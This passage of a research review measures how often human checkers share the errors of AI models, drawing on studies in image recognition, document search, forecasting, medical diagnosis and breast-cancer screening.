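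They compared the original ranking with each resampled one using Kendall's τ, which is the share of model pairs in the same order in both rankings minus the share in the opposite order. A τ of 1 means the rankings are identical. The average was 0.88, so if there were no ties, about 94% of pairs were in the same order and 6% were reversed. The broad order was fairly stable, and most of the uncertainty was about the order of models with similar scores.

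The Brain-Score ranking was also uncertain. A version of CLIP came first, but any of the top ten could have been second. This part of the reanalysis is less direct because Brain-Score does not keep models' answers to individual pictures. Klein and colleagues had to assume an accuracy for each model and simulate answers that would produce the published κ values.

The uncertainty comes partly from the small amount of human data. Most conditions in the 2021 study had four to six observers, each of whom saw 160 to 640 pictures. An evaluator who used these benchmarks to choose between two models with similar κ values would often be relying on chance.

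### The effect of a brief view

Some of the difference between people and models comes from what each can see. In 200 milliseconds, people see coarse shapes better than fine detail, while a model receives every pixel. Wolff and colleagues tested whether removing the detail would make a model's errors more human-like. They blurred the pictures before giving them to a CLIP-type model, without retraining it, and compared its answers with those of people who saw the unblurred pictures.

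| | κ with people | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP-type model, original pictures | 0.28 | 78% |
| Same model, pictures reduced to 64 × 64 pixels and enlarged again | 0.35 | 75% |
| Same model, blurred pictures | 0.37 | 72% |
| Another person | 0.43 | 72% |

Blurring closed more than half the gap between the model and the human-human baseline. It also lowered the model's accuracy to the human level, which raises the maximum possible κ, but this is unlikely to explain the whole improvement. Imagen, an image-generating model adapted for classification, was 71% accurate and had a κ of only 0.31.

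Other researchers had suggested that Imagen's errors were unusually human-like because it had learned to generate pictures. Wolff and colleagues offer the simpler explanation that Imagen reduces its input to 64 × 64 pixels. Reducing the CLIP-type model's input to the same size raised its κ above Imagen's.

The experiment shows how much κ can depend on whether people and the model receive the same information. The model's κ with people rose by about a third when its input lost detail that people had barely had time to see, even though its weights did not change.

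### False leads

Researchers often average results over weak and strong versions of a distortion, although a slight blur and a severe one may cause different kinds of error. The numbers that control the distortions are not comparable either, since a given setting for blur has no equivalent setting for contrast. In *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, Xu and colleagues instead sorted the distortions by how difficult they made the pictures for people. They used 14 of the distortion types from the 2021 study and scored each strength of each type:

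difficulty score = (mean accuracy on distorted pictures − mean accuracy on undistorted pictures)/standard deviation of accuracy on undistorted pictures.

The researchers converted the accuracies to log odds so that differences near 100% would not be compressed. A more negative score means greater difficulty. They then used a statistical model to sort the conditions into four groups: pictures about as easy as undistorted ones, mildly distorted pictures, severely distorted pictures, and pictures that people could only guess at. They left the last group out when they ranked the models, because errors on unrecognisable pictures don't show how people or models recognise things.

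Under mild distortion, people tended to miss the same pictures, and when two people missed a picture they often gave the same wrong answer. Xu and colleagues attribute this to "false leads". A slight distortion can hide what an object is but leave enough detail to suggest a specific wrong answer, so several people make the same mistake. Under severe distortion, less of this misleading detail remains, and people's wrong answers vary more.

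The same features of a picture appeared to mislead both people and some of the models. Under mild distortion, when people and these models both got a picture wrong, they gave the same wrong answer moderately often, even after a correction for chance. The match was particularly strong for power equalisation, a distortion that makes the balance of coarse and fine detail the same in every picture. This evidence is indirect, because Xu and colleagues relied on the overall rate of matching wrong answers and did not test what in a particular picture had misled people or models.

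False leads are a particular problem when a person answers without seeing the model's answer and only disagreements go to a third party, because matching wrong answers are never reviewed. When contrast was very low, people and models often failed on the same pictures but gave different wrong answers, so κ was high even though comparing their answers would have flagged many of the errors. Milder distortion does not necessarily leave more errors unreviewed in total, because people and models both make fewer errors on easier pictures.

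The ranking of models also changed with how difficult the images were. Xu and colleagues compared 31 models, including convolutional networks, vision transformers (which divide a picture into patches and relate each patch to all the others) and vision-language models (which learn from pictures and text together). To score each model, they averaged its κ and misclassification agreement, then divided the result by the same average for pairs of people.

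Vision-language models were the most consistently close to people. Convolutional networks were closer than vision transformers under mild distortion, but vision transformers were closer under severe distortion. No model came near the human-human baseline overall. It is unclear how much of this comes from the models' design, because the vision-language models had learned from different data, while the convolutional networks and most of the vision transformers had learned from the same ImageNet pictures. The vision-language models were versions of CLIP and BLIP, which are much older than current chat models that accept pictures.

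### Current multimodal models

*More Accurate, Less Human* tested 45 models, including much newer ones such as versions of GPT-5, Claude and Gemini, on 80 of the 160 silhouettes from the 2020 experiment, and compared them with the original ten people. Of the 34 models that were more accurate than people, four had a κ with people of at least 0.489, the baseline between two people. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest, at 0.589, followed by OpenAI's GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 Pro.

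This newer result does not contradict Xu and colleagues' finding that no model reaches the baseline, because they tested older models on many kinds of distortion and also took account of which wrong answer each model gave. The newer result concerns one kind of picture, and 80 pictures leave a lot of uncertainty. Errors also did not become steadily more human-like, as the later Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 had κ values of only 0.329 and 0.389.

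Most of the models that were more accurate than people were below the human-human baseline, which might suggest that people could catch more of their errors than of another person's. Converting κ and the accuracies into conditional error rates gives a different picture:

| | Accuracy | κ with people | Share of its errors that a person would also make |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78% | 0.589 | 78% |
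| GPT-5.5 | 76% | 0.510 | 69% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83% | 0.431 | 72% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84% | 0.372 | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 83% | 0.319 | 61% |
| Another person | 72% | 0.489 | 63% |

A person would share a larger fraction of Claude Opus 4.5's or Gemini 2.5 Pro's errors than of another person's. Both models still have a lower κ with people than people have with each other, because the models' higher accuracy lowers κ. Each model in the table made only 13 to 19 errors, so the percentages are rough.

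GPT-5.5 also gave some of the same wrong answers as people. It answered correctly on 61 of the 80 silhouettes but gave people's most common answer on 64, so on at least three silhouettes it gave a wrong answer that was also the most common answer among people.

Current models can also share a visual illusion with people. In *Vision-Language Models Reproduce a Human Mental-Extrapolation Bias in the Watanabe Illusion* (2026), people and five models judged which of several numbered dots a line segment pointed to. On a scale where 0 is correct, people were off by 4.15 on average, and the models were off in the same direction by 4.91 to 7.78. The experiment did not measure κ, but it is a clear example of a false lead, and a person who checked one of these answers by eye would probably accept a wrong dot.

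### What carries over to text and professional work

These experiments don't show how many errors a person would share with a model when checking a contract or a medical report. People saw each picture for far less time than a reviewer has with a document, and in the 2021 study a noise pattern then replaced the picture to limit further processing. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that people might have been more accurate with more time.

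Longer viewing would probably change which errors people make as well as how many. Wolff and colleagues expect that people would then move their eyes around the picture and start to reason about it, and that lapses of attention and slips of the hand would account for more of the remaining mistakes. Lapses would tend to make people's errors more independent of a model's, but reasoning could introduce new mistakes that the model shares. The brief-view experiments cannot show which effect would be larger.

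The causes of error may also differ between images and text. Blurring the images raised κ because the model had been using visual detail that people could not perceive. A person and a language model reading the same document are given the same words, so this source of difference largely disappears. A low κ on images is therefore weak evidence that people and language models make different errors on text.

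A model that gives human-like answers on one visual task may not do so on another. *More Accurate, Less Human* ranked models by how human-like their answers were on four tasks, including recognising silhouettes and choosing the odd one out of three colours. Correlations between the rankings varied from 0.15 to 0.62.

The picture experiments are more useful for suggesting what to look for. A contract clause with an obvious but mistaken reading could mislead, just as a slightly distorted picture can. An evaluator could test this by including such clauses among the items and counting how often the person and the model give the same wrong reading.

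## What has been found for language models

Studies have used different measures of the errors that people and language models share, so their results are hard to compare. Some count the items that both get wrong. Others check whether both pick the same wrong option, or how strongly the sizes of their errors correlate. Only the first measure gives the share of a model's errors that a person would also make.

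### How many errors people and models share

*Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?* (2026) compared how people and AI agents answer questions by searching a collection of 800 PDF documents, such as financial reports, legal papers and government forms. Both used the same keyword search tool, read the pages it returned and gave a short answer. On a test set of 500 questions, κ between the human answers and each agent's answers ranged from 0.06 to 0.24.

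The highest value was for Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which was about as accurate as people, at 82%. People missed 86 questions, 53 of which Gemini got right, and Gemini missed 54 that people got right. These counts are enough to fill in the table:

| | Person right | Person wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Gemini right** | 360 | 53 | 413 |
| **Gemini wrong** | 54 | 33 | 87 |
| **Total** | 414 | 86 | 500 |

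The counts give a κ of 0.25, close to the published 0.24. The researchers' conclusion that people and agents solve fundamentally different sets of questions is too strong, since both solved 360 of the 500. People also made 33 of Gemini's 87 errors, or 38% (95% interval about 28% to 48%). The expected share would be 17% if the errors were independent, so a person answering without seeing Gemini's answers would share about twice as many of its errors as the two accuracies suggest.

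The lowest κ values are even weaker evidence on whether people and agents have different strengths. The agents' accuracy ranged from 19.5% to 82.2%, and an agent at the bottom of that range cannot have a κ above about 0.10 with people this accurate. The study also has no human-human baseline, because it compares the agents with a single set of human answers.

People had found the right page but drawn the wrong answer from it on 64% of the questions that only they missed. Typical mistakes included listing the trousers a dress code allowed instead of those it didn't, and giving the second-largest penalty in a legal case instead of the largest. The researchers attribute many of these errors to tiredness. When people were given the right pages and didn't have to search, their accuracy rose to 99.4%. Gemini failed to find the right document on 43% of the questions that only it missed, and misread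 the right page on another 43%.

The choice of questions may also have affected the overlap. The researchers picked questions that separated strong models from weak ones, and reserved a fifth of the test for questions that no model they had tried could answer. They also reviewed the questions that every model and every person had missed, and corrected errors in the answer key. This removes some cases where a faulty key made everyone appear to be wrong, but it would not catch a faulty key on a question where even one model was marked correct.

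A much larger comparison found more overlap. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, assembled 3,957 items that resemble the work of overseeing AI, such as deciding whether an agent's plan is unsafe or whether a model is lying. Three people recruited online answered each item without help, and their most common answer counted as the human answer. The human answer was right on 62.5% of items, and the answer from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet was right on 65.3%. The human answer alone was right on 12.7% of items, and Claude's alone on 15.5%.

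The committees and Claude were both wrong on 22.0% of items, compared with 13.0% if their errors were independent. The committees were wrong on 63% of the items Claude got wrong, and the figure for Gemini was almost the same. Some of this overlap probably comes from pooling eight datasets of different difficulty. Only the committee was right relatively often on items about deceptive AI behaviour, while only the model was often right on items about bias and fairness.

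When two parties make different errors, combining their answers helps only if you can tell which answer is wrong. Someone who always knew which answer to trust would have been right on 78.0% of the items. But when Shi and colleagues chose between the two answers automatically, mostly by comparing how confident each party was, accuracy was on average 0.3 percentage points lower than that of the more accurate party alone.

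The overlap can differ greatly between datasets, even within one study. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), the errors of people and AI hardly overlapped on the Hidden Agenda dataset. Exactly one of the two was right on about 60% of its items, which implies a κ below zero. On most of the other datasets, including science questions and reading comprehension, the AI corrected far more human errors than people corrected AI errors. The researchers warn that some of these datasets contain only 5 to 14 items that people got right and the AI got wrong.

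A checker whose errors are nearly independent of a model's can still miss most of the model's errors. In *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (2026), a pair of fine-tuned language models and a panel of 48 experts evaluated 89 pitches for management research. The models were right on 56 and the majority of the experts on 37. Both were wrong on 20, which gives a κ of 0.03. But the expert majority was wrong on 58% of all the pitches, so it was also wrong on 61% of the 33 that the models got wrong.

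The next table compares these results with Arthur's puzzles, in which people chose the better of two explanations.

| Task and model | Model's errors | People's overall error rate | Conditional error rate | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document search, Gemini 3 Pro | 87 | 17% | 38% | 0.25 |
| Safety judgements, Claude Sonnet | about 1,370 | 38% | 63% | 0.39 |
| Management pitches, two fine-tuned models | 33 | 58% | 61% | 0.03 |
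| Arthur's puzzles, DeepSeek-R1 | about 17 | 21% | 52% | 0.24 |

In three of the four comparisons, people were much more likely to be wrong when the model was wrong than when it was right. κ doesn't show how serious this problem is, since it is almost the same for document search and Arthur's puzzles even though their conditional error rates differ. The human answers on safety judgements and management pitches are group votes, so an individual checker might share more or fewer errors with the model.

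### Whether people and models make the same mistake

Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, studied which everyday situations mislead people and models. They wrote 433 short prompts, each with two possible answers. In one, a painting is north of Ali, Ali turns around, and the reader has to say whether the painting is now north or south of Ali. Because each prompt has only one wrong answer, a person and a model who both get it wrong make the same mistake. The study tested 46 models and 142 people. Each person answered 55 prompts, and people were right 71% of the time.

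Many of the human errors were stable. Studdiford and Lupyan showed a second group of people some prompts twice, and estimated that those who got a prompt wrong the first time were about 3.8 times as likely to get it wrong again. Participants also wrote justifications for their wrong answers. Errors like these are a bigger problem for a check than random slips, because asking the same person to look again would often not remove them.

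Small changes in wording could also mislead nearly everyone. When a prompt said that coffee was on the table and Ali turned on the stove, 79% of people answered that the coffee would get colder, which the researchers count as correct. When stew replaced the coffee, fewer than 1% answered that the stew would get colder. Google's small model Gemma 4 12B was also sensitive to such changes. Across 96 such prompts, the strength of its preference for the correct answer correlated at 0.40 with people's accuracy.

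Some of these answers may be reasonable interpretations rather than mistakes. For example, if someone turns on a stove with stew nearby, a reader might assume they intend to heat the stew. The researchers acknowledge that their prompts are somewhat ambiguous, and they asked only for the more likely answer.

The prompts covered 11 topics in two formats, making 22 conditions. In 15 of them, Gemma's answers correlated with individual participants' answers about as strongly as participants' answers correlated with one another. The comparison is rough because each condition had only about 20 prompts. The correlations also don't show what share of Gemma's errors a person would make.

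The most accurate models resembled people less. DeepSeek-R1 was right on 90% of the prompts and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on 87%, and Studdiford and Lupyan say that such models avoided mistakes people often made. Part of the difference may come from the scoring, because the researchers could measure how strongly Gemma and the other open models favored one answer, but could score DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.2 only as right or wrong. People would not necessarily catch the errors these models still make, since people shared about half of DeepSeek-R1's errors on Arthur's puzzles.

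Questions with several wrong options show which wrong answer people and models each prefer. In *Do LLMs Make Mistakes Like Students?*, Liu, Sonkar and Baraniuk (2025) used 3,202 four-option test questions in six subject areas, with records of how many students had chosen each option. Students were right 60.5% of the time on average. The researchers compared the students with open Qwen and Llama models ranging in size from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters (a model's adjustable numbers).

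Models tended to favour the wrong options that more students chose. For five models with at least 7 billion parameters, the probability a model gave each wrong option correlated with the share of students who chose it (0.28 to 0.37). When models of any size answered wrongly, they chose students' most popular wrong option 49% to 59% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from picking a wrong option at random.

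Model size made only a small difference. The smallest Qwen model chose the most popular wrong option on 52% of the questions it missed, and the largest did so on 59%. These percentages describe different sets of questions, since the smallest model missed 1,781 questions and the largest missed only 435. The correlation for Qwen was about the same at 7 billion parameters (0.34) as at 72 billion (0.35).

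The 59% also overstates how often the largest model would give the same wrong answer as an individual student, because students who miss a question don't all choose the most popular wrong option. In an example from Liu and colleagues, 30% of students choose one wrong option, 20% another and 15% the third. If students' answers split this way on every question, the model's wrong answer would match that of a student who also missed the question about 39% of the time, not far above chance. The study doesn't report how often students and models missed the same questions, so its results don't show how many of a model's errors a student would catch.

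A model's estimate of difficulty is not a good substitute for data from people. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) found that larger models increasingly agreed with one another about which questions were hard, but their estimates did not reliably get closer to how hard students found the questions. An evaluator who uses a model to pick questions that people are likely to miss could therefore pick the wrong ones.

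### Errors in forecasts

A forecast can be slightly wrong or badly wrong, so researchers usually compare the size and direction of errors. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (Byun and Wilder, 2026) compares GPT-5's forecasts with 7,383 expert forecasts on 181 questions about future events from ForecastBench. It also compares people's predictions of effect sizes in 43 social science survey experiments with those of the smaller GPT-5-mini. Human and model errors had a correlation of 0.96 on ForecastBench and 0.22 on the survey experiments.

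#### When shared errors limit the value of advice

Byun and Wilder also worked out when positively correlated errors limit what a forecaster can gain from an AI's advice. They assume the forecaster knows how accurate their own forecasts are and how closely the AI's forecasts follow them, but not how closely the AI's forecasts follow the truth. The forecaster wants to use the AI only if doing so is guaranteed to reduce their average squared error for every plausible level of AI performance.

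Let δ be the lowest plausible covariance between the AI's forecasts and the outcomes, and γ the highest plausible covariance between the person's errors and the AI's. Let N be the share of the variance in the person's forecasts that is noise. Giving the AI's forecasts some positive weight is guaranteed to help only if

γ < δ × N.

The largest improvement that the forecaster can be sure of is

(δN − γ)²/(variance of the AI's forecasts).

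For example, suppose the outcomes have a variance of 1, the person's forecasts have a mean squared error of 0.40, and 40% of the variance in those forecasts is noise. If δ is 0.5 and the AI's forecasts have a variance of 0.6, the limit on γ is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20.

| Highest plausible covariance of errors (γ) | As a correlation | Guaranteed mean squared error with the AI's help |
|---|---|---|
| −0.10 | −0.35 | 0.25 |
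| 0 | 0 | 0.33 |
| 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.38 |
| 0.20 or more | 0.69 or more | 0.40 (no improvement) |

A forecaster with noisier forecasts can tolerate more correlation between their errors and the AI's, because N is larger. The limit on this correlation also depends on how uncertain the forecaster is about the AI. If they knew exactly how the AI's forecasts related to the outcomes, any new information in those forecasts would help, even if the errors were positively correlated. Keeping a record of past forecasts and outcomes can therefore make an AI more useful without changing the AI.

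Byun and Wilder tried to reduce the correlation between the model's errors and people's by changing the model's instructions. Only one of 12 combinations of instructions and dataset made it negative. In that case, GPT-5-mini was told to go against typical forecasters on the survey experiments, and the correlation fell from 0.22 to −0.34. The model's own squared error rose by about a quarter, but because its errors were different from people's, combining its forecasts with recalibrated human ones reduced the human error by 6%, compared with 3% under the ordinary instructions.

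#### How much of the correlation is chance

The 0.96 on ForecastBench does not necessarily mean that people and GPT-5 reason alike. An error is the difference between a forecast and the outcome, so any randomness in the outcome affects both errors. Suppose an event has a 50% chance of happening and two forecasters say 50%. Their forecasts are as good as possible, but both will be wrong by 50 percentage points in the same direction, whether or not the event happens.

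The effect can be very large. Suppose each of many events has a 50% chance, and two forecasters independently misjudge that chance with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The randomness of the outcomes adds 0.25 to the variance of each forecaster's errors, and the forecaster's own misjudgement adds 0.01. The correlation between their errors is then 0.25/0.26 = 0.96, although their misjudgements are unrelated.

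Randomness in the outcomes is unlikely to explain the whole result for GPT-5, however. For yes/no events, a forecaster who always said 50% would have a mean squared error of 0.25. In this dataset, people had a mean squared error of 0.514 and GPT-5 had 0.451, so both did much worse. If their average errors were near zero and they shared only the randomness, the correlation could be at most about 0.25/√(0.514 × 0.451) = 0.52. If their forecasts were both consistently too high or both consistently too low, randomness could account for more of the correlation, but that bias would itself be a shared error.

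These error rates are suspiciously high for expert forecasters. Telling GPT-5 to give an "unreasonable prediction" in the opposite direction from typical forecasters cut its error by more than half, to 0.216. This could happen if most of the 181 questions had surprising outcomes, or if the researchers made an error when matching forecasts to outcomes. The 0.96 therefore needs to be replicated before anyone uses it to plan a check.

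A simple way to reduce the effect of chance is to calculate the correlation separately for events that happened and events that did not. Within each group the outcome is always the same, so it cannot create a correlation by itself. In the example with two independent forecasters, the correlation within each group would be zero. With real questions some correlation would usually remain, because some events are easier to predict than others. The survey experiments have a similar problem, because the sampling error in each measured effect becomes part of both forecasts' errors, but this matters less when the correlation is only 0.22.

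### Why the overlap varies

These studies disagree partly because they measured different things. A κ of 0.24 for document search and a correlation of 0.96 for forecasts don't show that people and models are more alike at forecasting. The student study measured how often models preferred popular wrong options on questions they had missed.

How much people and models make the same mistakes also depends on the task. The strongest evidence comes from comparisons within a single study, such as Hidden Agenda against the other datasets, because differences in scoring between studies cannot explain the result. Even closely related topics can differ. Byun and Wilder fitted a rule for combining human and model forecasts on all survey topics except one, then tested it on the remaining topic. For immigration attitudes, the rule's squared error was about six times that of a rule fitted on that topic,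 while for agenda setting the two kinds of rule did equally well.

One likely reason is that some tasks allow more kinds of mistakes than others. In document search, an agent can look in the wrong place while a person finds the right page and misreads it. If both are given the same page, they can differ only in how they read it. The prompts about stew and paintings are more like the second case, and a single word could lead most people and models to the same answer.

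Wrong options written to attract people can also make a particular mistake more likely. When Liu and colleagues had the largest Qwen model judge each option without seeing the others, it chose students' most popular wrong option on 43% of the questions it missed, compared with 59% when it saw the options together. It also missed three times as many questions, so the format may not explain the whole difference. In tasks without a list of options, such as writing a summary, people's and models' mistakes can differ in more ways.

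The people in these studies ranged from students and online workers to expert forecasters, so differences in skill and training may explain some of the variation too.

The conditional error rate also depends on the model's ability, which is changing quickly. Better models will make fewer errors, but people may share a larger fraction of those that remain. In document search, about 23 of the 54 errors that only Gemini made came from failing to find the right document. If a newer agent stopped making those errors and nothing else changed, it would miss 64 questions instead of 87. People would still miss 33 of those 64, so the conditional error rate would rise from 38% to 52%.

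## What has been found for human experts in medicine

Physicians who diagnose written cases also miss most of the diagnoses that a language model misses. *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025) compared 40,762 physician diagnoses of 2,133 cases with the answers of five language models.

### Diagnosis from written cases

The cases came from the Human Diagnosis Project, an online platform where medical professionals write and solve cases. Each case describes a patient's symptoms, history and test results. Physicians entered either one diagnosis or a ranked list. The models (GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, Gemini Pro 1.0, Mistral Large and Llama 2 70B) each gave their top five diagnoses. A physician or model missed a case if none of their diagnoses was correct.

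Physicians missed 49% of cases on average, and the models missed between 34% and 54%. The published percentages are enough to work out the overlap for the most and least accurate models:

| | Most accurate model | Least accurate model |
|---|---|---|
| Model misses the diagnosis | 34% | 54% |
| Physician misses it | 49% | 49% |
| Both miss it | 24% | 34% |
| Conditional error rate | 70% | 62% |
| κ | about 0.29 | about 0.29 |

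A single physician would have found the diagnosis in 30% of the cases that the best model missed and 38% of those that the worst model missed. Physicians might have found more if, like the models, they had been required to list five diagnoses. They ranked the correct diagnosis first in only 20% to 26% of the cases that a model missed, and placed it lower on their list in the other cases they got right. More than half the physicians were still in training, but Zöller and colleagues found that these trainees were about as accurate as senior doctors.

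The cases are probably not typical of medical practice. Zöller and colleagues suspect that the platform's editors favoured instructive cases over very common or very rare ones. Physicians also made more errors on the platform's cases than other studies report for outpatient and emergency care.

Groups of five physicians did much better, missing only 22% of cases with their combined lists. They missed 45% of the cases that the best model missed, while a single physician missed 70% of them. Yet the groups had a higher κ with that model, at about 0.37, so κ was again lower for the checker that caught fewer of the model's misses.

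Physicians and models often gave different wrong diagnoses. When both were wrong, they ranked the same diagnosis first less often than they did across all cases, while two models were more likely to share a wrong diagnosis. A blind check that refers every disagreement between physician and model to a third party would therefore flag many of the cases both had missed.

This result depends on how accurately software determines whether two free-text diagnoses mean the same thing. Zöller and colleagues matched each diagnosis to an entry in a standard medical vocabulary. If a physician and a model both gave a slightly broader name for the right disease, both could have been marked wrong, which would inflate the number of joint errors.

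### Colonoscopy and X-rays

Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, published counts from seven sets of clinical data in which clinicians gave their own answer before seeing the AI's. Five of the sets used a simulated AI, so their overlap depends partly on which errors the researchers gave it. The largest set with a real AI had 21 endoscopists diagnose bowel lesions in 504 video clips:

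| | Endoscopist right | Endoscopist wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AI right** | 6,637 | 1,078 | 7,715 |
| **AI wrong** | 1,494 | 1,371 | 2,865 |
| **Total** | 8,131 | 2,449 | 10,580 |

Endoscopists were wrong in 23% of all their judgements, but in 48% of those where the AI was wrong. If their errors and the AI's were independent, both would be wrong 6.3% of the time, but both were wrong 13.0% of the time. The κ between their errors and the AI's is 0.36. The endoscopists all judged the same clips, so each AI error is counted once per endoscopist, and the AI's 2,865 errors come from only about 136 lesions.

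The other real AI looked for spinal fractures on X-rays, and its errors were almost independent of the orthopaedists' errors. The orthopaedists were wrong on 22% of the cases the AI got wrong and 21% of all cases, for a κ of 0.01. This result needs checking because Campagner and colleagues describe seven orthopaedists and 12 X-rays, which would produce 84 judgements, but their counts add up to 288.

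### Cancers missed in breast screening

*Population-wide evaluation of artificial intelligence and radiologist assessment of screening mammograms* (Kühl, Elhakim and colleagues, 2023) compared a commercial AI system with radiologists on 249,402 stored mammograms from a Danish screening programme. Two radiologists had originally read each mammogram, and the comparison used the first reader's assessment. The AI scores how suspicious each mammogram looks, and the researchers set the cut-off so that the AI would find the same share of cancers as the first readers.

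The women had 2,033 cancers, including 558 interval cancers, which doctors diagnosed after a clear screening but before the next one was due two years later. The first reader and the AI found almost the same number of cancers but disagreed on 23% of the 2,033. These figures are enough to rebuild the table, although each of the four inner counts could be off by about five because the 23% is rounded.

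| | First reader found it | First reader missed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AI found it** | 1,058 | 234 | 1,292 |
| **AI missed it** | 233 | 508 | 741 |
| **Total** | 1,291 | 742 | 2,033 |

The first reader missed 36% of all the cancers and 69% of those the AI missed. κ is 0.50. These figures cover only missed cancers, so they don't show whether the two raised false alarms about the same healthy women.

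The Danish data also allow a rough comparison with a second radiologist, who read each mammogram without knowing the first reader's decision. A third radiologist settled disagreements. Kühl and colleagues do not publish a table comparing the first two readers, but their other results imply that the two disagreed on about 410 cancers and both missed about 490. The first reader therefore missed about 75% of the cancers the second reader missed, and their κ was about 0.55. By this estimate, the first reader caught only a slightly larger share of the cancers the AI missed than of those the second reader missed. This difference may be partly because the second readers were usually more experienced, so the cancers they missed may have been harder to see.

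Results were similar in a 2020 evaluation of three commercial AI systems by Salim and colleagues. The best system missed 18.1% of 739 cancers and the first reader missed 22.6%, according to Physician's Weekly. At least one of the two found 88.6% of the cancers, according to a summary on cancer.fr, so both missed 11.4%. The first reader therefore missed 63% of the cancers that the system missed, and κ between the two is about 0.45.

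### When nobody raises the alarm

These figures depend on how the researchers learned which women had cancer. A woman normally has a biopsy only if someone finds her mammogram suspicious. If she has cancer but nobody finds her mammogram suspicious, the data list her as healthy. The table therefore omits cancers that everyone missed, which makes the overlap look smaller than it is.

In *Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations*, Martiniussen, Sagstad and colleagues (2022) studied 487,118 women in Norway whose mammograms two radiologists had read independently. Women had further tests only if at least one radiologist flagged their mammogram, so none of the 3,024 cancers found at screening could have been missed by both.

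The next table adds the cancers that were found later. Some counts are approximate because, for certain women who were flagged and then cleared by further tests, Martiniussen and colleagues do not report how many radiologists had flagged them. The conditional error rate here is the share of one radiologist's misses that the other also missed, assuming the two were equally accurate.

| Cancers included | Flagged by both | Flagged by one | Flagged by neither | κ | Conditional error rate |
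|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Found at screening | 2,327 | 697 | 0 | −0.13 | 0% |
| Also those found in the next two years | about 2,380 | about 820 | 735 | about 0.5 | about 64% |
| Also those found at the next screening | about 2,460 | about 1,110 | 2,385 | about 0.6 | about 81% |

With two years of follow-up, each radiologist would catch only about a third of the cancers the other missed, rather than all of them, as it would appear judging by the first row alone.

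The same thing happens when one of the readers is an AI. In the Danish study, a cancer that the AI and the first reader both missed could still be found at screening if the second reader noticed it, so the screening data contain some joint errors, but far fewer than when interval cancers are included. Of the 1,475 cancers found at screening, the AI missed 309, and the published totals imply that the first reader also missed between 23% and 39% of those. With interval cancers included, the first reader missed 69% of the cancers that the AI missed.

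Counting only cancers found at screening also favors the radiologists over the AI. The Danish AI read the mammograms years later, so only the radiologists' alarms could lead to a biopsy. The first reader found 85% of the cancers diagnosed through screening, and the AI found 79%. Among interval cancers, the first reader flagged 7% and the AI 23%.

Letting the AI flag mammograms during screening solves only part of the problem. In *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* (2026), a high AI score was enough to send a mammogram to a meeting of radiologists, so cancers that only the AI flagged could enter the data. But the study counted women as healthy if the meeting recommended no further tests. Cancers that the radiologists and the AI all missed would still be absent from the data.

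In other settings, an evaluator could examine a random sample of the items that neither party flagged. This works poorly when errors are very rare. In the Danish study, the AI and the first reader both passed roughly 240,000 mammograms, including 508 with a cancer they missed. A random sample of 1,000 of these mammograms would contain about two of the missed cancers.

### What follow-up can repair

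Longer follow-up of screened women reveals more of the cancers that both the human readers and the AI missed. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's mammography AI on the records of 115,973 British women, with up to 39 months of follow-up. The AI missed 9% of the cancers found at the original screening. It missed 46% when the count also included interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings, and cancers found at the next screening.

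These figures imply that the AI missed about 919 cancers. Ordinary screening by two readers had not led to a diagnosis for about 843 of these (92%), compared with 56% of all the cancers in the study, so its failures and the AI's overlapped heavily.

But longer follow-up also adds cancers that nobody could have seen at screening. Oberije, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Prognostic Factors of Cancers Identified by Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, point out that some may not have existed yet. In Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025), *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, radiologists looked again at the mammograms of 119 Swiss women with interval cancers and found nothing abnormal in 69% of them.

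Removing such cancers can greatly change the result. Suppose 69% of the Danish interval cancers were also invisible, and the AI and the first reader both missed all of them. Excluding them would remove 384 joint errors. Of the remaining cancers, the first reader would have missed 35% of those the AI missed (124 of 357), compared with 22% overall, and κ would fall from 0.50 to 0.17. The errors would still overlap more than expected by chance, but much less than in the full table.

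Evaluators should include cancers that are not visible when estimating how many cancers screening will miss, but exclude them when asking whether a more careful checker could have caught the AI's errors, since no amount of care would reveal them.

Other cancers are missed even with follow-up, because they grow too slowly to be diagnosed before it ends. It is not obvious how long follow-up should last. When Kühl and colleagues added cancers diagnosed at the next screening and up to seven years after the original one, the share that the first reader had found fell from 63.5% to 31.5%. Many of the added cancers were probably not visible at the original screening.

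Most of these studies also credit the AI with finding a cancer if it flagged the woman's mammogram, even if it marked the wrong spot. In *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms* (2026), an AI marked the correct place in 35% of 46 interval cancers and the wrong place in 24%. Kelly and colleagues found that their AI flagged 25% of interval cancers but located the exact lesion in 58% of those. Counting the rest as misses would add a joint error for each cancer the radiologist had also missed.

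### Experts as checkers

Medical training does not make a person's errors independent of an AI's. In the written cases, the colonoscopy clips and the breast-screening studies, clinicians were wrong much more often on cases the AI got wrong than on cases in general. They would still have caught a useful share of the AI's errors, from about 30% in the written cases to about half in colonoscopy.

Shared difficulty probably explains part of the overlap. In *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system, including 1,017,208 mammography screening examinations* (2025), an AI scored 107 of 5,977 cancers found at screening in Norway among the least suspicious 70% of mammograms. Only 12 of the 107 had looked more suspicious than "probably benign" to both radiologists. In *How do AI markings on screening mammograms correspond to cancer location?* (2024), radiologists reviewed 24 cancers with low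 AI scores and considered only five clearly visible, although they knew that each woman had cancer.

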